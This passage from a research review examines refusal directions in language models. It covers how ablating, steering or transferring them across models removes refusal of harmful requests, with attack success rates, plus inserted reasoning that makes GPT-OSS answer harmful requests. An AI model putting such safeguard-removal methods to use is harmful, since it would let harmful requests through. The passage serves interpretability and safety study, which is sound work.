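In Llama 3.1, the moral directions reproduce most of the effect on refusal, about the same share as they do for judgment. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal draws on broad moral content. He also checked whether the moral directions might represent only harmfulness, and found that four directions built from requests of varying harmfulness covered only 21 per cent of the moral directions that affected Llama's refusal.

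Four directions built from positive and negative sentiment covered 24 per cent. Harm is therefore unlikely to explain the whole transfer, but it is still unclear how much of what moves Llama's refusal is specifically moral. Testing a range of sentiment directions would help show whether emotional tone has a similar effect.

The contrast with OLMo-3 also depends on the layer. At layer 16, OLMo-3's refusal transfer is 0.42 below its judgment transfer. At layer 12, where he tested Llama, the gap is only 0.10. He calls Qwen's slightly larger gap of 0.12 unresolved, yet he still classifies OLMo-3 as responding to harm at layer 12. The two models' refusal transfers are still far apart at that layer, at 0.43 and 0.85, but he reports no intervals for them. The models probably differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

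The Qwen result comes from 19 pairs, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.69 for refusal transfer and −0.04 to 0.25 for its gap from judgment. Only 0.6 per cent of resamples of the pairs fitted the pattern in which refusal depends only on harm. Qwen's refusal therefore seems to use more than the single harmfulness direction, but it is unclear from these data whether it uses moral content as broadly as judgment does. Of the three models tested by swapping, only OLMo-3 fits the harm-only account.

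He did not run the sweep on GPT-OSS. In the text that model writes while reasoning, the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with the part of the moral subspace orthogonal to the harmfulness direction. He labels this evidence as correlational, since it does not show that perceived harm moves the model towards refusal.

OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 are more alike in how they assemble the refusal signal. In OLMo-3, the top attention head supplies 11.7 per cent of the heads' total contribution to the refusal component, the top ten supply 45 per cent, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. Llama's attention contribution is also spread over many heads. The MLPs write about 38 per cent of the signal in OLMo-3 and 30 per cent in Llama. None of the leading heads in either model carries mainly harm or mainly moral content by his criteria. The similarity in mechanism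 is loose, since many different computations could be spread over many heads.

### When each model commits to refusing

Reblitz-Richardson also tested how late in the network a swap can still change the refusal signal. For each pair, he copied harmful content into the harmless request, then copied harmless content into the harmful one. For Llama 3.1, he used 36 pairs that the model refused about half the time, so that refusal could either increase or decrease.

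At layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers, adding harmful content raised the refusal component by 0.142 (95 per cent interval 0.086 to 0.212), but removing it changed the component by only −0.014 (−0.084 to 0.052). Removing it at layers 8, 12 and 14 lowered the component, and the intervals excluded zero. He infers that Llama's refusal is fixed before layer 16. In OLMo-3, removal still lowered the component at layer 16, and in Qwen2.5 both adding and removing harmful content worked at the layer he tested.

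"Commits" may be too strong a word for what happens in Llama. If whether the model refuses were already fixed by layer 16, adding harmful content there should have had no effect either. A simpler possibility is that earlier layers have already written a refusal signal into the residual stream. Removing the harmful content at layer 16 would not erase that signal, but adding harmful content could still cause later components to write one.

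The choice of layer nearly produced a false difference between families here too. Reblitz-Richardson measured the asymmetry between the two kinds of swap as

A = (|adding| − |removing|) / (|adding| + |removing|)

which is positive when adding harmful content has the larger effect. At layer 16, Llama scored 0.82, as if its refusals could be switched on but not off. At layer 12, it scored −0.28 (−0.47 to 0.03), and OLMo-3 scored −0.54 (−0.81 to −0.32). These intervals overlap, so most of the apparent contrast came from measuring Llama after its refusal signal had formed.

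In his companion note on measurement, Reblitz-Richardson lists this among six errors that produce a plausible number instead of an obvious failure. Another occurs when a model refuses nearly everything, so the effect of a swap has no consistent sign. He found each error in only one or two of the four models, so it is unclear how common they are elsewhere.

For GPT-OSS, he changed text instead of activations. Before the model finished reasoning about a request, he inserted an argument that the request was harmful or that it was acceptable. Arguing that the request was harmful made the model refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests. Arguing that it was acceptable made the model answer 6 of 10 harmful requests that it normally refused, and 5 of the same 10 in a repeat. With ten requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 60 per cent rate is about 31 to 83 per cent.

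The arguments for answering also moved the refusal component towards compliance, but the components along about one in five random directions moved as far. So the experiment shows that the text of the reasoning can change the outcome, but not that it does so through the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson calls GPT-OSS "reversible" and Llama "early", but these labels come from different experiments.

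He suggests that models whose refusal depends on broader content may also commit sooner. Llama is the only model in the panel that does both, so any other peculiarity of Llama could explain the data equally well. He acknowledges that the four models also differ in developer, size, tokenizer and training. Varying the training of a single base model would be a better test than adding a fifth family.

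### What ablation costs in each family

Reblitz-Richardson then removed a difference-in-means refusal direction from three of the models. He measured how often each refused harmful requests and how accurately it answered 48 two-choice questions about moral conduct. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
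| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0 | 47.5 | 75.0 | 60.4 |

OLMo-3 answered two more questions correctly, Qwen three fewer and Llama seven fewer. Llama's accuracy fell by 14.6 points, with an interval of 6 to 25 points. Removing random directions of matched size left Llama's accuracy at about 75 per cent, so the loss is specific to the refusal direction, or at least to directions like it.

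The loss of accuracy also does not depend on Llama ceasing to refuse. At half strength, the intervention lowered accuracy by 8.3 points (2 to 17) while the refusal rate stayed at 90 per cent. Reblitz-Richardson explains this by his earlier result. If Llama's refusal depends on broad moral content, a direction estimated from its refusals will carry some of that content, and removing the direction will damage judgment. That is plausible, but Llama's refusal and judgment directions were almost perpendicular just before the reply, so the damage probably arises in later layers, through the kind of interaction that makes perpendicular directions fail the independence test.

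Llama's remaining refusal rate of 47.5 per cent may reflect the particular direction and intervention as much as the model, so it is weaker evidence of a difference between model families than it appears. The edit changed the weights of only one layer in each model, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from every layer. Siu and colleagues got higher compliance from the same Llama model, with attack success rates of 63 and 84 per cent for two different directions, although their prompts and scoring were different.

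In OLMo-3, the refusal direction looks necessary for refusal when it is removed by editing the weights, but not when it is removed from one layer's output. Reblitz-Richardson tested the second method separately on 100 harmful requests, and refusals rose from 62 to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and stopped refusing 17, though in those 17 cases it opened with agreement and then steered away from the request. Removing five random directions changed no decisions.

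In that test, removing the moral-judgment direction raised refusals by 12 points, from 62 to 74 (interval 6 to 19). This fits poorly with the claim that OLMo-3's refusal depends only on harm. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgment contributes to refusal or the direction only lies near whatever controls it.

### Smaller models from the same families

*Refusal Structure Across Models*, an informal replication, suggests that models within one family can differ more from each other than families do. It describes the same ablation test on seven chat models, with directions estimated from matched harmful and harmless prompts. A language model judged compliance with 100 harmful prompts, and the table gives the highest compliance rate for any single direction.

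| Model | Best compliance with one direction removed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | about 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 15% |

In Llama 3.2 1B, the experimenter then removed the four best directions together, and compliance rose by 15 points to 36 per cent. The experimenter took this as a sign that refusal in the smallest Llamas occupies several dimensions. The rise is about two standard errors if the two rates are independent, and the experimenter had picked the four directions because removing them gave high compliance. The result could also fit a single refusal direction, since removing four imperfect estimates of it would work better than removing one.

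The large gap between the Llamas is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1 8B is far more like the Qwen and Gemma models than the two smaller Llamas, so a result from one Llama can't be assumed to hold for the whole family. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because the two Qwens are about as small as Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.2 also differs from Llama 3.1 in training, and the write-up mentions both size and training as possible causes.

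The same write-up gives some independent support for early commitment in Llama 3.1 8B. The directions from different layers were most alike in the later half of the network, but those from about a third of the way through had the largest effect on replies. The author takes this to mean that early layers determine whether Llama refuses and later layers pass the signal on.

### The failure on GPT-OSS-20B

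The strongest counterexample to the single-direction claim comes from GPT-OSS-20B. Unlike most of the models so far, it is a reasoning model, which writes out a reasoning trace before its reply, and a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, in place of one MLP, and a router sends each token through a few of them.

Reblitz-Richardson tested three refusal directions on requests he had not used to estimate them. The direction from the end of the prompt turned 4 per cent of refusals into coherent answers, and the direction from the last token of the reasoning trace turned none. A third direction, averaged over the whole trace, removed 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. He concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model and that refusal is spread over many contributions.

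He reports these figures without the number of requests or a comparison with random directions. The missing comparison matters little for the two failures, since a control mainly guards against mistaking general disruption for success. To support his conclusion, he would need evidence that his search would have found a working direction if one existed. Three failed candidates cannot establish that none exists, and other researchers had already found one that works under different conditions.

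### Experts, reasoning and training as explanations

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B with its reasoning phase skipped. When they subtracted a single difference-in-means vector from the residual stream at one layer, the model answered 94 per cent of 100 harmful requests. When a system prompt told it to be safe, it answered 66 per cent with one prompt and 83 per cent with another. Without the intervention, it answered at most 10 per cent.

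A mixture-of-experts design does not rule out control of refusal by one direction. The same method gave attack success rates of 77 to 92 per cent in Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, and 90 to 94 per cent in Ai2's OLMoE. These rates overstate the method's effect, because without it OLMoE already answered 35 to 64 per cent of the requests, and Mixtral answered 46 per cent when it had no system prompt.

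Marbut and colleagues then looked for the refusal signal inside individual experts. When they could choose from many layers, a vector estimated from one expert's output had, on average, 78 per cent of the full vector's effect. At the layer and token used for the full vector, the average was 54 per cent. Much of the signal thus reaches the residual stream through experts, but some bypasses them or is in other layers.

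Other researchers had identified "safety experts", which the router selects more often for harmful prompts. Vectors from these experts steered refusal better than vectors from randomly chosen experts in GPT-OSS, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. Marbut and colleagues suggest that safety experts may detect harm while other experts produce the refusal, which would match the two-stage account. Combining vectors from two experts in GPT-OSS reduced the attack success rate to 5 per cent or less, but the model may not have refused more, because many of its failed replies under expert-level steering were neither refusals nor answers.

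Marbut and colleagues skipped the reasoning phase, which might explain why their single vector worked when Reblitz-Richardson's directions failed. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) examined how the reasoning trace affects refusal in a Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Steering turned 39 per cent of refusals into answers when the model kept its original trace, 70 per cent when it had no trace, and 94 per cent when it wrote a new trace under steering.

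After Yang and colleagues stopped steering, the new trace alone preserved 48 per cent of this effect. The text of a trace can therefore influence whether the model refuses, because the model rereads it at every later step. An intervention on activations has to overcome any reasons for refusal in the trace, but it can also change the reasoning the model writes there. So the trace doesn't fully explain the GPT-OSS result. If Reblitz-Richardson ablated the direction while the model wrote its trace, as his account of incoherent generation suggests, his setup was closest to the one that worked best for Yang and colleagues.

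*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) conflicts more directly with the failure. It reports removing refusal directions from four models that reason before they reply: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four. The effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and removing the directions typically lowered performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 per cent. In the original thirteen models, the average loss on knowledge and reasoning tests was under one percentage point.

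Neither the experts nor the trace can fully account for the 4 per cent. How the researchers estimated the direction may matter. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared harmful or borderline prompts that a model consistently refused with ones that it consistently answered. This contrast tracks refusal more closely than one between harmful and harmless requests. Reblitz-Richardson also describes his refusal directions as a contrast between refused and answered requests, but he says only that the prompts for the GPT-OSS test covered many categories. The scoring methods also differ, because Yamaguchi and colleagues graded replies from 0 to 1, which gives credit for partial answers.

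Training is another possible explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to recall a written safety policy in its reasoning trace and consider whether a request breaks it. The other three models learned to reason by imitating larger ones, and their developers document no such training. To test how much the trace matters, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled five traces for each prompt and five replies for each trace. They then compared the spread of scores across all 25 replies with the spread among replies to the same trace.

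| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop comes from calculating the standard deviation within small groups and then averaging. If the trace had no influence and one reply in 25 happened to comply fully, the standard deviation would be about 0.20 over all the replies but would average only 0.08 within the groups of five. This effect could explain part of the halving in the two distilled models, but it is too small to explain GPT-OSS's fifteenfold drop. Once GPT-OSS has written its trace, the outcome is therefore almost fixed.

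They also cut traces off after each sentence and had the model complete them again, using 32 prompts whose outcome depended on the trace. In the distilled Llama, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused, even when the alternative first sentences meant nearly the same thing. In GPT-OSS, the outcome was determined gradually over the trace. A model that builds up its refusal over many sentences has more chances to recover from an intervention, which would fit the safety training GPT-OSS received. But GPT-OSS is also the largest of the four models and the only mixture-of-experts model, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

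Opening sentences from the distilled Llama had broadly the same effect on the distilled Qwen. The two models come from different families but learned to reason from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both inherited the pattern from DeepSeek-R1, though they did not test it. If so, the source of a model's later training can affect how it refuses more than the family of its base model does.

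Explaining the 4 per cent would require applying the directions from all three studies of GPT-OSS to the same requests, with and without a reasoning trace, and scoring all the replies the same way. If every direction worked without the trace and failed with it, the model's reasoning would be restoring the refusal. If only Reblitz-Richardson's directions failed, the problem would be how he estimated them.

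## Whether a direction carries over from one model to another

In nearly every comparison so far, researchers estimated a separate refusal direction for each model. The thirteen-model study did this too, so it is evidence that the same method works across models, but not that the models share a refusal direction. A stricter test is to take a direction found in one model and try it in another.

### Why two models need a map

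The cosine between refusal directions from two separately trained models means nothing without a map between their activation spaces. If someone reorders the coordinates of a chat model's residual stream and rearranges the weights to match, the new model gives exactly the same reply to every prompt, for the same reasons. But if the refusal direction was (1,0) and is now (0,1), the cosine between the two is 0.

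Researchers learn a map between two models by running the same prompts through both and fitting a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's. They can then use the map to convert a direction from one model to the other and test whether it affects refusal there.

How much a success shows depends on the data used to fit the map. Suppose the map has the form Mx + c, and the experimenter fits it on the same harmful and harmless requests that define the refusal directions. If it predicts the average activation of each group correctly, then

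Mμ(harmful) + c = μ′(harmful)

Mμ(harmless) + c = μ′(harmless)

where μ′ is an average in the second model. Subtracting one line from the other gives

Mr = r′

A map fitted on harmful and harmless requests turns the first model's difference-in-means vector into the second model's, regardless of how either model uses it. Intervening on the second model with the mapped vector would therefore only repeat the ordinary experiment with that model's own vector. A map fitted on neutral text avoids this problem because it has not learned the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

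Another important control is to send random directions through the same map, since any large change to a model's activations can disrupt it enough to change its replies. Experimenters also usually try several kinds of map and keep the one that works best, so they should choose the map using some model families and test it on a family they held out.

Even if a direction transfers under all these controls, that would show only that the two models share geometry, and they could still refuse by different mechanisms. For example, two toy models could represent every prompt identically with two coordinates, the first for how dangerous the content is and the second for whether the text is a request to act on. Harmful requests lie at (2,2) and harmless ones at (0,2). One model refuses when the coordinates add up to more than 2.5, and the other refuses only when both exceed 1. The refusal direction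 is the same in both models and transfers perfectly between them. But if a user asks for a translation of a very dangerous passage, at (3,0), the first model refuses and the second translates it.

### Refusal directions among seven models

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with maps fitted on about a thousand general instructions and no refusal data. They used three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion, and Gemma 2 2B. These seven models form 42 ordered pairs of source and target.

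Many earlier maps pair each layer with one layer of the other model, usually at the same relative depth. For example, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer et al., 2025), cited by Sudakov and colleagues, mapped a single pair of layers and checked how the mapped activations changed the model's behaviour. The newer method predicts each layer from a weighted mixture of all the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. The largest weights mostly fell on a band of layers at a similar depth, and keeping only the layer with the largest weight made the maps less accurate.

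The researchers tested the maps on 300 new prompts by checking whether each mapped activation was closest to the real activation for the same prompt. The maps passed this test in 81 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the relative sizes of the models, compared with 69 to 76 per cent when the researchers paired layers by relative depth and about 0.3 per cent for guessing. The models therefore arrange ordinary prompts similarly enough for a map to generalise from a thousand examples.

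For refusal, the researchers mapped the receiving model's activations into the other model's space, shifted them along that model's refusal direction, and mapped the resulting change back. The table shows their attack success rates on 387 AdvBench requests, in per cent, averaged over the model pairs of each kind. They tested only one Gemma model, so Gemma has no within-family pair.

| Family that supplied the direction | Llama receives it | Qwen receives it | Gemma receives it |
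|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 81 | 38 | 14 |
| Qwen | 48 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemma | 65 | 44 | no pair |

The average rate is 54 per cent within families and 39 per cent across them, but this gap comes entirely from the Llamas. The Qwen models responded less to each other's directions than to those from Llama or Gemma. The rate also depends heavily on which model supplies the direction. Qwen2.5-7B's direction averaged 60 per cent in the other six models, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's averaged 16 per cent.

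For these rates, the researchers tuned the strength and sign of the push for each pair of models, using separate harmful prompts. They also tested each pair with the setting that had worked best in the model that supplied the direction. With that setting, the average over all pairs fell from 43 to 36 per cent. Transfer between Llamas stayed at about 80 per cent, while transfer from Qwen2.5-7B to the three Llamas fell from 85 to 24 per cent.

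The Llamas therefore seem to share the scale of the push as well as its direction. This is the study's clearest sign of similarity within a family, but it may come more from how the two smaller Llamas were made than from a common design, because Meta produced them partly by pruning and distilling larger ones. Between Qwen2.5-7B and the Llamas, the direction carries over but its scale does not.

Sudakov and colleagues found that transferred directions gave an average rate between that of unsteered models and that of models steered with their own directions. The results for individual pairs don't include those two baselines, which makes it harder to compare a transferred direction with the model's own. The low rates in Gemma could mean that its refusal differs from that of the other models, that it is hard to steer with any direction, or that the maps are poor. The maps involving Gemma were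 less accurate than the others, so poor maps are at least part of the explanation. Even so, Gemma's direction gave a rate of 87 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B, while Llama's direction gave 17 per cent in Gemma.

### Why a working transfer may say little about geometry

Across the methods that Sudakov and colleagues compared, more accurate maps did not transfer refusal better, which suggests that transfer does not depend on matching geometry. The table shows how often each map placed a prompt's activation closest to the right counterpart, and its average attack success rate on AdvBench.

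| Map | Closest to the right prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture of layers | 81–85% | 43% |
| Layers paired by relative depth | 69–76% | 31% |
| Mixture weighted by layer similarity | 54–63% | 38% |
| Separate linear map for each layer pair | 54–63% | 35% |
| Optimal transport | 3–4% | 36% |

Optimal transport matches the features of two models by moving one set onto the other with the least total movement. It rarely found the right prompt, yet it transferred refusal better than the map based on relative depth. A plain neural network that took in all the layers at once did slightly better than the learned mixture, with a rate of 45 per cent, though it matched prompts much less accurately.

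One explanation is that steering can work even when the map gets most of the geometry wrong. As with the directions for different kinds of refusal, a mapped direction needs only a small overlap with whatever triggers refusal if it is applied strongly enough, and the researchers tuned that strength.

In six pairs, the learned map worked best with the sign reversed, so that pushing towards refusal made the receiving model answer more harmful requests. All six used directions from the two smallest Qwens, and their success rates ranged from 2 to 40 per cent. Siu and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they added large multiples of a refusal vector to Gemma 2 9B. The map may have reversed the direction, or the push may have disrupted refusal without acting on the signal that normally controls it. Sending random directions through the same maps would help distinguish these explanations, but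 the study used only other maps as baselines.

### A claim that refusal is universal

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports much stronger transfer and does include a random-direction control. It covers eight pairs of models, mostly from the Qwen3-VL and Ministral families. Its method describes one model's refusal direction as a mixture of twenty concepts, such as mathematics, legal language and politeness, then rebuilds the mixture from the receiving model's directions for those concepts.

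Before the intervention, the receiving models refused 92 to 99 per cent of harmful prompts. Afterwards they refused none in the two pairs within a family, and 1 to 14 per cent in the four pairs between Qwen and Ministral. Accuracy on school arithmetic and simple coding hardly changed. The controls for one pair of models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Ministral-3-3B, gave these changes in the refusal rate:

| Intervention | Change in refusal (points) |
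|---|---|
| Transferred refusal mixture | −81.0 |
| Random direction | −2.1 |
| Layers matched at random | −5.6 |
| Mixture for mathematics | +1.2 |

The controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation. Cristofano concludes that refusal has a similar composition across models and that it transfers without harmful prompts or refusal labels from the receiving model.

The appendix contradicts the second part of this conclusion. One of the twenty concepts contrasts harmful requests with harmless fact-checking, another contrasts compliance with refusal, and a third contrasts stock refusals with blunt demands. Cristofano measured all three in the receiving model. The harmful-request concept is close to the contrast researchers normally use to estimate a refusal direction. In the example the paper charts, it is also among the concepts most strongly correlated with refusal.

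The rebuilt direction may therefore be largely the receiving model's own refusal direction, obtained in the usual way. The controls can't rule this out, because none of them keeps the harm and refusal concepts while removing the information that came from the other model. One such control would use the receiving model's harmful-request direction alone. If that worked as well as the full mixture, the transfer would have contributed nothing. Another test would be to repeat the experiment without the concepts related to harm and refusal and see whether the transfer still works.

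The paper also lists GPT-OSS-20B as a receiving model, with refusals falling from 94 to 8 per cent. It is unclear whether this is OpenAI's model, because a note in the paper describes it as an anonymised internal research model, but the bibliography cites OpenAI's. Until this is cleared up, the result should not count for either side of the dispute over whether a single direction controls refusal in OpenAI's model.

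Sudakov and colleagues kept refusal data out of their maps and found weaker and less even transfer. The two studies also differ in their models, interventions and scores, so the concepts may not explain the stronger result. Sudakov and colleagues' study is still the better guide to how much carries over, because its separation is stricter.

### From a base model to its chat version

A base model and its chat version share coordinates, so their directions can be compared without mapping one model's coordinates to the other's. This comparison tests whether chat training strengthened a refusal direction that the base model already had or built a new one.

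The evidence appears to conflict. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024) reports that base models also refuse some harmful requests, and that refusal directions from chat models work in them. But in OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the base model's harmful-minus-harmless direction and the chat model's refusal direction, about twice the level for matched random directions.

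That low cosine is not due to noise, because its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.147 to 0.162 and estimates of each direction from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical. Over 13 pretraining checkpoints, the base model's direction settled into its final form, but its cosine with the later chat direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.155 with a cosine of 0.999 for the model's representation of moral content, but the 0.999 was measured between a late stage of pretraining and the finished base model, before any chat training. The fairer comparison is between the moral representation after fine-tuning and its base version, which had a cosine of about 0.76. This still suggests that chat training changed the refusal direction much more than the representation of moral content, and that it did not rearrange the model's activation space in general.

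A chat direction can work in a base model even when its cosine with the base direction is as low as 0.155, because the effect of adding it depends on its overlap with whatever the base model uses to produce a refusal. Suppose the base model refuses according to the component along a direction u, and the base and chat directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with u. Their cosine with each other could be anything from −0.5 to 1, so it could easily be 0.155, yet adding either direction would push the model towards refusal equally strongly.

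The direction extracted from the base model may be a poor estimate of the direction that model actually uses. A base model has had no chat training, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts at the chat template tokens may mostly reflect topic and wording. The direction extracted from the chat model could overlap more with the one the base model uses than the direction extracted from the base model does.

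Adding a direction more strongly can also make up for a low cosine. The cosine between the chat and base directions is 0.155, so even if the base model refused strictly according to its own harmful-minus-harmless direction, adding the chat direction at about 6.5 times the strength (1/0.155) would have the same effect as adding the base direction. Ablating the chat direction, however, would remove only about 2.4 per cent (0.155²) of a signal along the base direction. So if adding the chat direction to a base model causes refusal and ablating it stops refusal, the base model probably already uses something close to it. If only addition works, the overlap may be slight.

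Finally, the two results come from different models. Kissane and colleagues' work predates OLMo-3, and developers differ in their pretraining data and chat training. A base model trained on many conversations with chatbots may have learned more of the chat model's refusal direction than one that was not. Adding and removing that direction in OLMo-3's base model would show whether the two results conflict.

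### Comparing how models order prompts

Researchers can also compare models without a map, by asking whether they put the same prompts in the same order. Each model gives a prompt p a score along its own refusal direction:

s(p) = r̂ᵀh(p)

where h(p) is the prompt's activation in that model. Reordering the coordinates changes r̂ and h(p) together and leaves the score as it was, so the comparison is valid between models of any family or width. Spearman's rank correlation then measures the agreement between two models:

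ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of prompts and d is the difference between a prompt's ranks in the two models. The value is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Two models can have a high ρ simply because both separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If a set is half harmful and half harmless, and both models score every harmful prompt above every harmless one, ρ will be about 0.75 even if their orders within each half are unrelated. Comparing the order within the harmful prompts alone is therefore more informative.

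An informal study posted on a forum compared how 100 harmful requests rank along the refusal directions of nine models from five families, ranging from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. Its author built each direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful and harmless requests. The rankings were very similar. When the author tested each model's ranking against the consensus of the other eight, the average score was 0.963, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Base models gave nearly the same ranking as chat models.

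The author then wrote 20 sets of four sentences that varied harm and grammatical form separately. For example, one set had two instructions to write a tutorial, one on making a bomb and one on making a candle, and two statements describing bombs or candles. Grammatical form affected the scores far more than harm did. In 77 per cent of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one on a scale meant to measure danger. The agreement between the models' scores had mainly reflected how closely a sentence resembled an ordinary instruction.

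This shows that models can agree closely on an order for reasons unrelated to refusal, since DistilGPT-2 had no safety training and still agreed with the rest. An ordering test therefore needs models without safety training as a control. Agreement between chat models supports a shared representation of refusal only to the extent that it exceeds their agreement with those controls. The result does not show that the usual refusal directions track grammar, because difference-in-means directions compare one set of requests with another, and the forum study did not test whether its own directions control refusal.
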